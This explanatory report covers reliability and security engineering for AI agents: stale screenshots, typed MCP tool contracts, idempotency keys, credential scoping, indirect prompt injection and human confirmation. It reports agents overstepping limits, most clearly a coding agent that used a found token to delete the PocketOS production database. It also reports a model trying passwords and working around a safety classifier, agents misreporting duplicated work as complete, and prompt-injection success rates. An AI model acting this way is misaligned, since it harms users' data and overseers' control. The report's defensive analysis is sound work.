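An agent that uses a screen takes a screenshot, sends it to a model, waits for the model to choose an action, and then clicks. If the page changes during the wait, the agent acts on a different state from the one it checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. People usually notice when a page moves under the pointer, but the agent can't detect the change until its next screenshot.

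*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) describes three kinds of change that can make a correct decision wrong before the agent acts on it. In a layout change, something else appears where the agent is about to click, so a click meant for "Place order" might land on an advertisement. In a data change, the button stays in place but the facts behind the decision change. For example, the agent decides to buy because the price is below its limit, but the price rises before it clicks. In expiry, the action stops being valid, as when a one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it.

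Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five live websites. All ten failed every data and expiry case, and seven also failed the layout cases. The three that passed the layout cases select a page element, such as a particular button, while the others mostly click at screen coordinates. An agent that selects a button by its identity can still find it after it moves, but this doesn't help when a price changes.

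The model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to choose an action. For one of the agents, Jiang and colleagues added software that recorded changes to the page's structure, text or layout during this time. Just before each action, the software checked this record and cancelled the action if the page had changed. The agent failed all 14 cases without the software, but made no wrong action in ten runs of each case with it. Simply warning the agent that pages can change made no measurable difference.

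The check took less than 0.05 seconds, but about 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click. The researchers tried to time page changes to fall in this gap and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one method and 3 of 1,000 with another.

The protection can also stop the agent unnecessarily, because many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. The software can detect only what reaches the browser, so it misses a price increase that the supplier makes on its server without updating the page.

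Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the same gap on a desktop. Across ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the time between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23. Xu's defence takes another screenshot just before the click, compares both the area around the target and the rest of the screen with the first screenshot, and looks for suspicious new windows. These checks add less than 0.1 seconds.

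The defence stopped the action in all 180 trials where a new window or message had visibly changed the screen. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be nearly 10%. When Xu changed what a web page would do without changing its appearance, the defence stopped the action in only 1 of 45 trials, and Xu attributes that one to unrelated movement on the page. The two screenshots were effectively identical, so comparing them could not have revealed the change.

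Software that reads the page's structure, like Jiang and colleagues', could detect some of these changes, but it would miss a desktop window that opened in front of the browser, which Xu's screenshots can catch. Combining the two defences should therefore cover more cases than either alone, but neither study tested this. The studies also don't show how often these changes spoil ordinary work, because the researchers scheduled most of the changes to fall within the gap.

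When an agent detects a change, looking again and starting over can make matters worse, as Chen and Wang (2026) found in *One Step, Four Clocks*. One of their tasks was to click a moving balloon. At a slow speed, the agent hit it in all 100 trials by keeping its original decision. When the agent started over after the balloon moved, it missed every time, because the balloon moved again while the model was running. At twice the speed, the original click always missed too. Updating only the click's position from a newer screenshot, without another model call, succeeded in all 100 trials at both speeds.

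An updated position doesn't help if the decision is out of date. An agent that was about to buy buffer within its budget needs to reconsider if the price has risen above that budget. Chen and Wang's updates were also specific to each of their simple tasks, so they don't provide a ready-made method for ordinary websites.

A benchmark that waits for the agent to answer can hide failures caused by changes that occur while the agent is thinking. In one comparison, an agent received the same changing screenshots at the same times under two conditions. It succeeded in 96% of trials when its original answer stayed valid while it was thinking, and in 29% when the task kept changing.

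Closing the gap completely requires checking the condition and carrying out the action in a single step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit a click together with a condition, such as the button's identity, and carry out the click only if the condition still holds. Browsers do not currently offer this, and even if they did, they could check only the information they have about the page. Only the supplier's server can check whether the price and stock are still the same when the order arrives.

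## Typed interfaces and what they guarantee

A typed interface accepts only named operations whose arguments have declared types, units and ranges, and rejects any other request before acting on it. If the server enforces these rules, they apply to requests from any model. An API request to buy a buffer can also include the agent's price limit, which a click on "Place order" doesn't. The supplier's server needs that limit in the order to check it against the current price.

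### Building a typed call

Take the dispensing half of the buffer task, with 100 microlitres for each well. If the robot's software accepts free text, such as "add some buffer to the plate", it has to guess what the agent meant. The laboratory can tighten the interface one check at a time:

| Check added | An error it blocks | An error it still admits |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name: "dispense" is one of a few defined operations | A request to "top up" the plate, which nobody has defined | "Dispense" with the volume "a little" |
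| Argument kinds: the volume is a number | The volume "a little" | A bare 100, meant as microlitres, which the robot reads as millilitres |
| Units: the volume includes its unit | A bare 100 | "100 millilitres", written by mistake |
| Range: 1 to 200 microlitres | 100 millilitres | 10 microlitres instead of 100 |
| Precondition: the robot has no record of liquid in the well | A second dose in the same well | The right volume of cleaning fluid |
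| Allowlist: the liquid is one of the laboratory's approved buffers | Cleaning fluid | An approved buffer that is wrong for this experiment |

The range check has to cover the unit as well as the number. If the interface accepts both microlitres and millilitres but only checks that the number is at most 200, an order for 100 millilitres passes even if the intended amount was 100 microlitres, which is a thousand times less. The simplest solution is to accept only microlitres.

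Unlike the other checks, the precondition depends on the robot's state as well as the request, so it is reliable only if the robot's records are accurate. If a technician has filled a well by hand, the robot may still list it as empty.

The errors that pass all six checks are requests that could be legitimate for a different task. For example, a volume of ten microlitres or a particular buffer could be wrong for this experiment but right for another. Zhu and Cai describe such arguments as valid but semantically wrong. Catching them requires comparing them with the task.

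### What the Model Context Protocol specifies

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and the agent's harness contains a client that calls them. In its July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, which describes the arguments in JSON Schema format. For example, a schema can require a volume to be a number from 1 to 200 and a liquid to come from a fixed list. Servers must validate all inputs. When a value is out of range, the server returns an explanation that the client should pass to the model, so the agent can correct its request.

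According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision also lets tool authors use any keyword from the 2020 edition of JSON Schema, including conditional rules. An author could, for example, set one numerical limit for microlitres and another for millilitres.

MCP doesn't require anyone to declare units. In the specification's example of a weather tool, the temperature is a number, and only the description mentions Celsius. A model can read that description, but the software that validates the number doesn't use it, so a Fahrenheit reading would pass.

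Tool authors can also add annotations, such as whether a tool only reads data or whether a client can safely repeat a call. If an author adds none, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that these annotations are hints, because a server could falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A laboratory that needs a guarantee has to enforce it by other means, such as permissions. Many servers also omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

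MCP therefore gives the laboratory a standard place to write its limits and specifies that servers should check them. Whoever builds the server has to choose the right limits and write code that applies them. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) takes a similar view of security and calls for careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools.

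### When an order times out

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether a client sends it once or several times. "Set the basket to one bottle" is idempotent, but "add one bottle" is not. Placing an order isn't either, unless the supplier has designed it to be.

Suppose the agent orders a bottle and the supplier accepts the order, but the reply never arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, as it would if the order had never reached the supplier. If it resends the order without checking, the laboratory gets two bottles.

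The agent can instead look up its recent orders before retrying, and stop if the first order is there. This works when the supplier has already recorded the order. But if the request is still waiting in a queue, the agent finds nothing and orders again, and the supplier later processes both requests.

A unique request key, usually called an idempotency key, prevents a retry from creating a duplicate order. The agent attaches a key such as "buffer-0412" to the first request and uses the same key if it retries. The supplier stores the key with the result. When a second request arrives with that key, the supplier returns the original order instead of creating another. This works whether the first request failed, succeeded or is still on its way. If the agent generates a new key for the retry, however, the supplier treats the retry as a new order.

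Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose a request without a key times out. In one case the supplier never executes it, and in the other the supplier executes it δ seconds later. New orders take λ seconds to appear in the supplier's records. An agent that always completes a lost order within T seconds must send it again by then. If

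δ > T + λ

the two cases look identical until the agent has sent the second request. It will therefore also send one when the first is merely late, and the laboratory will get two bottles.

Waiting can help if the supplier guarantees that it will execute a request within Δ seconds or not at all. The agent can then wait Δ + λ seconds and check once. Few APIs document such a limit.

Under MCP's July rules, a client can't resume a broken connection and must send the lost request again with a new request ID. Because the ID changes, it can't serve as an idempotency key, so the server's author has to add one as an ordinary argument. A broken connection doesn't show that the order failed. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the disconnection as a cancellation, but the instruction to stop work is only a "should", and the supplier may already have accepted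 the order.

The same issue arises when a server pauses a call to ask the user something. The client answers by sending the original call again with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that resending the call is a retry. A server that reserves a bottle before asking for confirmation could therefore reserve a second one when the answer arrives.

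MCP's handles are one way to avoid duplicates. The July revision removed sessions, so a server that has to keep track of a shopping basket gives the agent a handle, such as a basket number, to include in later calls. If the server rejects a second checkout of the same basket, the number works much like an idempotency key.

### Model, harness or tool contract

Two studies from August and September 2026 measured how often agents duplicate actions when requests go wrong. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (August 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. They wrapped the agent's tools in software that checked whether an action had already happened before retrying it, and they attached a key to each attempt.

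The study had 300 runs, with 25 for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. But the researchers told the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and not to use keys. The comparison therefore shows that checking works better than retrying blindly, but it doesn't measure how much the wrapper would improve an agent that could decide for itself how to retry.

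Li's September study addresses that question with a much larger experiment of 25,930 runs. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li deliberately introduced faults and counted duplicates from a record of every action the services carried out. The study compared the influence of the model, the harness and the tool contract. The tool contract is what each service guarantees about its operations, such as whether it accepts keys.

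When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of runs. The strong models' rate rose to 56% when the request was still in transit, and to 74% when the network delivered one request twice. After a double delivery, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate, so only an idempotency key on the first request can help.

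Li also tested a wrapper like Mansoor and colleagues' on four models. The wrapper reduced the weakest model's duplicates from 40% to 35% but did not help the other three, which already tended to check for themselves.

Changing the tool contract helped far more. In the original services, only 2 of the 11 operations that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li then let every such operation accept one and changed nothing else. The same four models attached keys in 98% of runs with faults, and their duplicate rates fell sharply:

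| Fault | Original services | Keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Action completed, but the agent saw a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Action completed, but the agent saw a server error | 21% | 6% |
| Request executed after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Only part of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of late requests, and none of these retries produced a duplicate.

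Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes before checking performed the action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys available, agents did so in 92% of runs and took about one minute.

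Whether the model or the tool contract mattered more depended on the fault. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation explained by Li's statistical analysis, and the tool contract accounted for 30%. For late or repeated requests, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. These percentages are exploratory because Li decided to separate the faults this way only after planning the study. The experiment with keys is stronger evidence because only the contract changed.

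The harness accounted for 3% or less in both groups, based on a comparison of three commercial harnesses with a minimal one. All four behaved similarly. A harness can still cause duplicates. When Li added a layer that automatically retried failed requests without reporting the retries to the model, as many software libraries do, the share of runs with exactly the right number of actions fell from 72% to 50%.

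Letting an agent check its earlier actions can even make it overconfident. In runs with certain faults, the strongest models created duplicates 28 to 31% of the time when they could look up earlier actions, but 13% of the time when they couldn't. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who was simulated and always knew the truth, which a real operator might not.

The agents rarely noticed their mistakes. In 90% of the runs with duplicates in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed.

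These percentages apply only to runs with faults, so they don't show how often a laboratory would receive an extra bottle in normal use. Li found no duplicates in runs without faults. The tasks also ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. In matched runs with six models, removing that instruction raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve.

### Rules for sequences and data flows

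A series of correctly typed calls can still produce a forbidden result. If an interface limits each order to one bottle, an agent can still place ten orders. Each order satisfies the schema and has its own key, which correctly identifies it as a separate request. The laboratory needs a rule that limits the total ordered for the task to one bottle. Because MCP no longer keeps sessions, the server or another program has to track that total.

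*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can list and change calendar events and send emails. When a user's medical appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why. The agent is allowed to read the calendar and to send the email, but together these actions reveal the user's medical treatment.

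Doshi and colleagues propose two kinds of rules. Sequence rules control the order of calls, for instance by requiring the agent to notify every participant after it changes a meeting. Data-flow rules control where information can go, for instance by keeping the user's private details out of emails to anyone else, even if the agent has rephrased them.

Software outside the agent would enforce these rules by inspecting each call before it runs. It would block some actions, require others and let safe ones proceed automatically. The user would need to confirm only uncertain cases. The laboratory could use the same approach to stop an agent from including confidential experimental details in a message to the buffer supplier.

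Knowing which information is private is difficult. An agent's model processes its whole context at once, so a private detail can influence any later output. A simple rule could block the agent from sending any email once it has read the calendar, but then it couldn't notify anyone of a change. A more flexible system could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Doshi and colleagues would extend MCP so that servers must label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. These labels would have to be correct, because the rule would let the email through if a server marked the medical appointment as public.

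The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a rule. Alloy quickly found a way to leak private data, but found none once the proposed restrictions were added. Harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting, were still possible under the restrictions. Alloy checks every sequence only up to a chosen length, and the test used a model of the system rather than a working agent. The test showed that the rules could be consistent and useful, but the team had not yet built the software to enforce them.

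### Clicks, delegated tasks and device commands

Rules like these are harder to apply on a website, where a mouse click may contain only screen coordinates. A program that enforces a one-order limit must first work out what each click will do. The agent also has no general way to attach an idempotency key to a click. Zhu and Cai recommend using structured calls where they are suitable and applying the same policy when an agent falls back to the screen.

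The agent can pass the purchase to another agent as a structured request through Agent2Agent, but a status such as "completed" doesn't prove that the second agent bought the right bottle.

A simulator that accepts the same commands as the robot can reveal a missing unit or an excessive volume before the real run.

Device commands can include physical units and limits, but laboratory equipment has long lacked a common way to describe them to agents. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), previewed on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026), is Anthropic's attempt to provide one.

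MHS gives each device a driver, the software that translates between a computer and the machine. Anthropic describes simple commands for reading and changing a device's settings, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". Users add information in ordinary language, including facts the device's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives speed and angle limits for a robot arm as examples.

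Agents can send commands through MCP, a command line or code files. A code file can run a series of commands without calling the model at each step, which is useful when a device has to act faster than the model can respond. But a check in the agent's conversation could then miss the individual commands. Limits on commands therefore need to be in the driver or the device itself, where they apply to all three routes.

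The laboratory still has to supply the right limits and decide what happens when a command is repeated. Setting a temperature to 37 degrees twice is harmless, but dispensing 100 microlitres twice puts 200 in the well. Anthropic's announcement does not describe a standard way to prevent this, so whoever writes a liquid handler's driver may need to add a request key or a record of which wells are full.

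Anthropic also says that its models' physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and that it is developing further safety tests before making the standard open source. In one early trial at the biotechnology company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to help Claude recognize that the problem was physical rather than a software bug. A command to dispense 100 microlitres of a foaming sample could use the right units, stay within every limit in the driver, and still deliver the wrong amount.

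## Credential scoping and untrusted content

A typed interface can reject a malformed order, but a correctly formed order can still come from an agent that should not be placing it. Services decide which requests to accept by checking the credentials that accompany them (keys, tokens and logged-in sessions). Credential scoping means limiting an agent's credentials to what its task needs, for as long as it needs them. These limits matter both when the agent makes a mistake and when someone else influences what it does.

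### The parts of a scoped credential

A scoped credential has six parts. For the purchase of one bottle, a laboratory could fill them in like this:

| Part | Setting for the buffer purchase |
|---|---|
| Resource: what the agent can act on | The laboratory's account with one supplier, and one catalogue number |
| Operation: what it can do there | Read the price and stock, create an order, look up that order |
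| Value limit | One bottle in total, for at most $60 including delivery |
| Expiry | After 24 hours, or once the supplier confirms the order |
| Passing on: whether another agent can use it | No |
| Required approval | None within these limits; the laboratory manager for anything else |

The supplier's server has to enforce these settings. If the $60 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the key still allows spending above it. The one-bottle limit has to apply to the total across all orders made with the key. A scope can also be too narrow. Without permission to look up its order, the agent couldn't check whether a request that timed out had gone through.

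Some services already offer most of these restrictions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets customers limit a token for one of its products to reading or writing, a single app, certain network addresses and a set lifetime. With the address restriction, a copied token doesn't work from other addresses. If a supplier's keys have no spending limit, the laboratory can set one on the payment card.

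### Identity, permission and found keys

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what they may do. Many API keys don't separate the two, because the service accepts the key from anyone who presents it. If an agent copies the laboratory manager's key from a laptop and uses it, the supplier treats the agent's request as the manager's.

In Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026), a platform that runs agents across servers, computers and phones, an agent connected to a device still needs permission to use it. Each permission specifies a caller, a device, the allowed operations and a single run, and on supported routes the software checks it again before acting. In six tests, the researchers withdrew a permission partway through a run, and the platform blocked the agent's next write each time.

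An agent can find access that nobody decided to give it, such as a token in an old configuration file or a browser that someone left logged in. This access works just as well as the permissions that a delegator grants deliberately.

Agents sometimes look for access they were not given. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes an early version that was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation. The model tried common passwords and eventually got in by another route someone had left open. Anthropic calls such cases very rare. It found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored.

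### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The database was hosted on Railway, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

Jer Crane, the founder, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and, without asking anyone, sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production data.

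Crane says he created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had access to the whole account, the widest of four levels, and that narrower levels existed. Crane's description of the token's purpose is compatible with Abdelwahab's description of its access.

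Railway did have a way to restrict tokens, contrary to Crane's claim. Its *Public API* page lists a project token that reaches only one environment, such as staging. In January, Railway (2026) had also announced a login method that lets users choose which projects an outside application can reach. Crane's complaint that tokens can't be limited to particular operations is better supported. The tokens on the page differ in which resources they reach, and none is limited to domain changes. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another customer had asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

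The accounts of the backups differ mainly because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. He believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, in line with Railway's documentation, and restored the service from a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, but Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. By 30 April, both Crane and Railway said the data was back (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*), although PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday without their bookings.

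That recovery doesn't mean every deletion on Railway is reversible. A customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same help in a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply called this a very different scenario, because the PocketOS safeguard covers deletion of the volume itself.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion request is much better evidence, and both companies quote the same request.

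### Which scope would have prevented it

Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed, but whether it did depends on where the domains were. Crane says only that they belonged to "our services". If those included the live service, the token needed access to production, where the database was.

| Restriction on the token | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Domain changes only | Yes |
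| Staging environment only | Yes, but it couldn't have managed the live service's domains |
| Production environment only | No |
| Expiry once the domain work was done | Yes, if that was before 24 April |
| A person's approval for every deletion | Only if that person noticed which volume it was |

Limiting which operations a token can perform is therefore the most dependable answer, and Railway's ordinary tokens had no such limit. Railway has since reduced the damage that an overly broad token can do. Its API used to delete volumes immediately, but it now delays deletion by 48 hours so that users can undo it, as the dashboard already did.

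In another accident, limiting the agent's operations would not have been enough. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had kept the software from correctly distinguishing real resources from duplicates to clean up. The agent needed delete permission to remove the duplicates, so only a limit on which resources it could act on could have protected the originals. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

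### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Nobody attacked PocketOS or Grigorev, but an attacker can exploit the same excess authority by putting instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a web page, an email or a document. This is called indirect prompt injection. For example, if a product page contains hidden text giving a new delivery address, a purchasing agent might send the laboratory's buffer there.

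Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority but someone without that authority directs how it is used. A classic example is a shared program that can write to a company's billing records. A user who isn't allowed to change those records tells the program to save its output under the records' file name, and the program overwrites them. Every permission check passes because the program is allowed to write there. Similarly, the supplier sees a valid key and a valid order, and can't tell that a stranger chose the address.

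Agents often have to follow instructions they come across, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, and this makes these attacks harder to stop. An agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. If a user asks for a summary of a software issue and the issue depends on another one, a good agent may decide to summarize both. An attack differs from this in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers can check which site a piece of code came from and confine it, but current agents have no equally reliable way to do this with instructions in text.

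### How often attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection varies greatly with the environment and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

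Later models did much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against attackers who had refined their methods on the test scenarios or on earlier models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking:

| Environment | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success against the safeguarded Opus 5 |
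|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Desktop | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The last column matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Attackers had 200 attempts at each coding and desktop scenario, but only 10 at each browser scenario. All three environments had probes that check incoming material for injected instructions, but only the browser tests also had a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar ones.

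More capable models were not necessarily more resistant to attack. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

Anthropic compared its models with other companies' models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. The probability of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that companies use their own methods to test resistance to injection and that nobody independently verifies the results.

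A new model can resist prompt injection better in some settings and worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the model became more vulnerable to malicious text that users paste in themselves. When a technician pastes a supplier's email into the conversation, the supplier's words become part of the user's message and may look like the user's instructions.

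Anthropic's injection results for Opus 5 don't include how many legitimate tasks the safeguards interrupted. A buyer needs that number because a filter that blocked every supplier's website would stop every attack from those sites, but would also prevent the laboratory from ordering anything. The system card describes one false alarm, from a different classifier that checks proposed code changes. That classifier wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5, which then ran the classifier itself to find out what had triggered the block and work around it.

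### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security engineers want more than a low attack success rate because, even if a guard refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can keep searching for the other 1%. They recommend enforcing limits with ordinary software, which follows the same rule every time, instead of relying on the model to detect attacks.

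In CaMeL (2025), an influential design of this kind, the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's request. Other software can then trace the program's steps and where each piece of data goes, to check that the plan matches the user's goal.

For the buffer purchase, the program might read the price from the supplier's page, compare it with $60, and order one bottle for the laboratory's address. Hidden text on the page can't add a second order or change the address, because the program takes only the price from the page. The page can still give a false price, so the supplier's server has to enforce the spending limit.

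FIDES uses the same approach of expressing the solution as code, and Doshi and colleagues' data-flow rules serve a similar purpose.

These designs work best with tools whose operations have a clear meaning, which a mouse click at a screen position doesn't have. ceLLMate, a system for browser agents, therefore applies its rules to the messages that the browser sends to a website. An order, for example, leaves the browser as a message that software can inspect, whichever clicks produced it. Website developers have to supply information about what the messages mean.

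An agent that has to fix its plan before reading anything is also less flexible. For example, it can't decide to summarize a second issue after finding it mentioned in the first. This matters little for the buffer order, because the laboratory knows the steps in advance, but it would matter much more for an open-ended request to find out why an experiment failed.

### What each environment lets a delegator restrict

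An API key can be given narrow permissions if the service supports it. A logged-in browser usually can't be restricted this way, because it has all of its user's permissions on that site. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but the user's session also gives it access to everything else the user can reach. Anthropic says browsers give attackers many routes of attack, including advertisements and embedded documents, and many actions to exploit, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

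The laboratory can reduce this inherited authority by giving the agent its own account with the supplier, in a browser profile with no other logins. If the supplier allows different roles, the account might be able to fill a basket but not change the delivery address. When an agent passes work to another agent, the second should receive only the authority its part of the task requires.

A simulator needs no live keys. It can use invented accounts and a fake supplier, so an order accidentally sent to the real supplier would fail. It also needs to be isolated from outside networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes models that got from test environments into the real systems of three organizations.

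Permission to use an instrument should be limited to a specific device, sample and time. For the buffer task, that might mean one liquid handler, the plate with a particular barcode, and the hour the laboratory has booked the machine. Permission for the device alone would let the agent dispense into a colleague's plate, and permission without a time limit would still work the next morning, when the deck holds something else. *Nexus* already ties permissions to a device, an operation and a run, though its tests used computers and phones. Tying them to a sample also requires the robot to identify the plate before dispensing, for instance by reading its barcode.

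### The cost of narrow scopes

A common objection to narrow scopes is that they take too long to write, so people choose wide ones or widen narrow ones after the first error message. The PocketOS case supports this, since Abdelwahab says the easiest path through Railway's setup produced a token with more access than the work required.

Services can make it easier to choose narrow permissions. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lets users of the AI model-sharing site pick ready-made sets of permissions, such as "Read-Only" or "Inference", and lets guide writers link directly to the right one. The menu also includes "Full Access", so users can still grant more access than they need. Railway now advises developers to choose the narrowest token sufficient for the task.

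The effort also depends on how often a task recurs. A laboratory that orders buffer every month can write the scope once and issue a new short-lived key for each order. The objection is stronger when tasks vary and change midway. If the user in the GitLab example next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write comments, but it may need to read more. Christodorescu and colleagues would like software to work out such permissions from the user's request, but they consider this an unsolved research problem. Requests are often vague, and by the second one the agent has already read outside text that could influence its new permissions. Clearing the agent's memory before setting new permissions is safer but loses useful work.

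When nobody can write a good scope in advance, the laboratory can start by allowing only reading and reversible changes, then grant wider access for a specific task and a limited time. If someone widens a key's access for one afternoon, having the key expire that evening reduces the risk that the access will outlast the decision that justified it. On Railway, for instance, narrowing a person's access through groups doesn't change what an existing workspace token can reach.

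Narrow keys also protect little if the agent can still reach wider ones. The PocketOS agent looked for another token after it hit a credential problem, and an agent with a newly restricted key will hit more such problems. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can't be true if the agent can also read a file containing an account-wide token. Before giving an agent its buffer key, the laboratory should therefore remove other keys from the agent's machine, or run the agent under a separate user account that can't open them.

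## Human confirmation before an action

A scoped key can block an order for ten bottles of buffer, but sometimes a laboratory needs ten. The agent then has to ask someone with the authority to approve an exception. Confirmation is a person's decision about a proposed action, made early enough to change the outcome. The harness has to hold the action until the person answers and cancel it if the answer is no. The person also needs enough information to tell a good action from a bad one. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive too late.

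Notification, monitoring and later review don't meet this definition. An email saying that the order has shipped is a notification, because the recipient isn't asked to decide anything. A technician watching the agent's screen is monitoring it and may manage to step in, but the agent doesn't wait for the technician. An accountant who checks the month's orders afterwards is reviewing them and can only try to undo a mistake.

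Suppose an agent pays for a bottle and then shows the laboratory manager an "Approve" button. This is only a notification, because pressing "Reject" can't reverse the payment. The button would provide real confirmation if the bank only reserved the money until the manager answered.

Suppose the manager approves a plan that reads "order buffer, then fill the plate". The manager could have rejected it, so the approval confirms the choice of steps, but it doesn't confirm the purchase, because an order for 100 bottles would also fit the plan. To cover the purchase, the plan would have to state the product, quantity, price and address, and the harness would have to block any order that differed.

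Telling an agent to ask before acting does not guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### What a person can approve

| What the person approves | Example | Errors this can catch | Errors this can miss |
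|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Buy one bottle of buffer" | A misunderstood or unnecessary task | Any mistake in carrying it out |
| A plan | "Compare two suppliers, then order from the cheaper one" | A missing or unwanted step | Wrong arguments, or problems that arise later |
| A single call | One bottle of a given product, $48, to the laboratory's address | A wrong quantity, price or address | A problem created in an earlier step |
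| A class of actions | "Any order under $60" | A kind of action nobody wants | A bad order under $60 |
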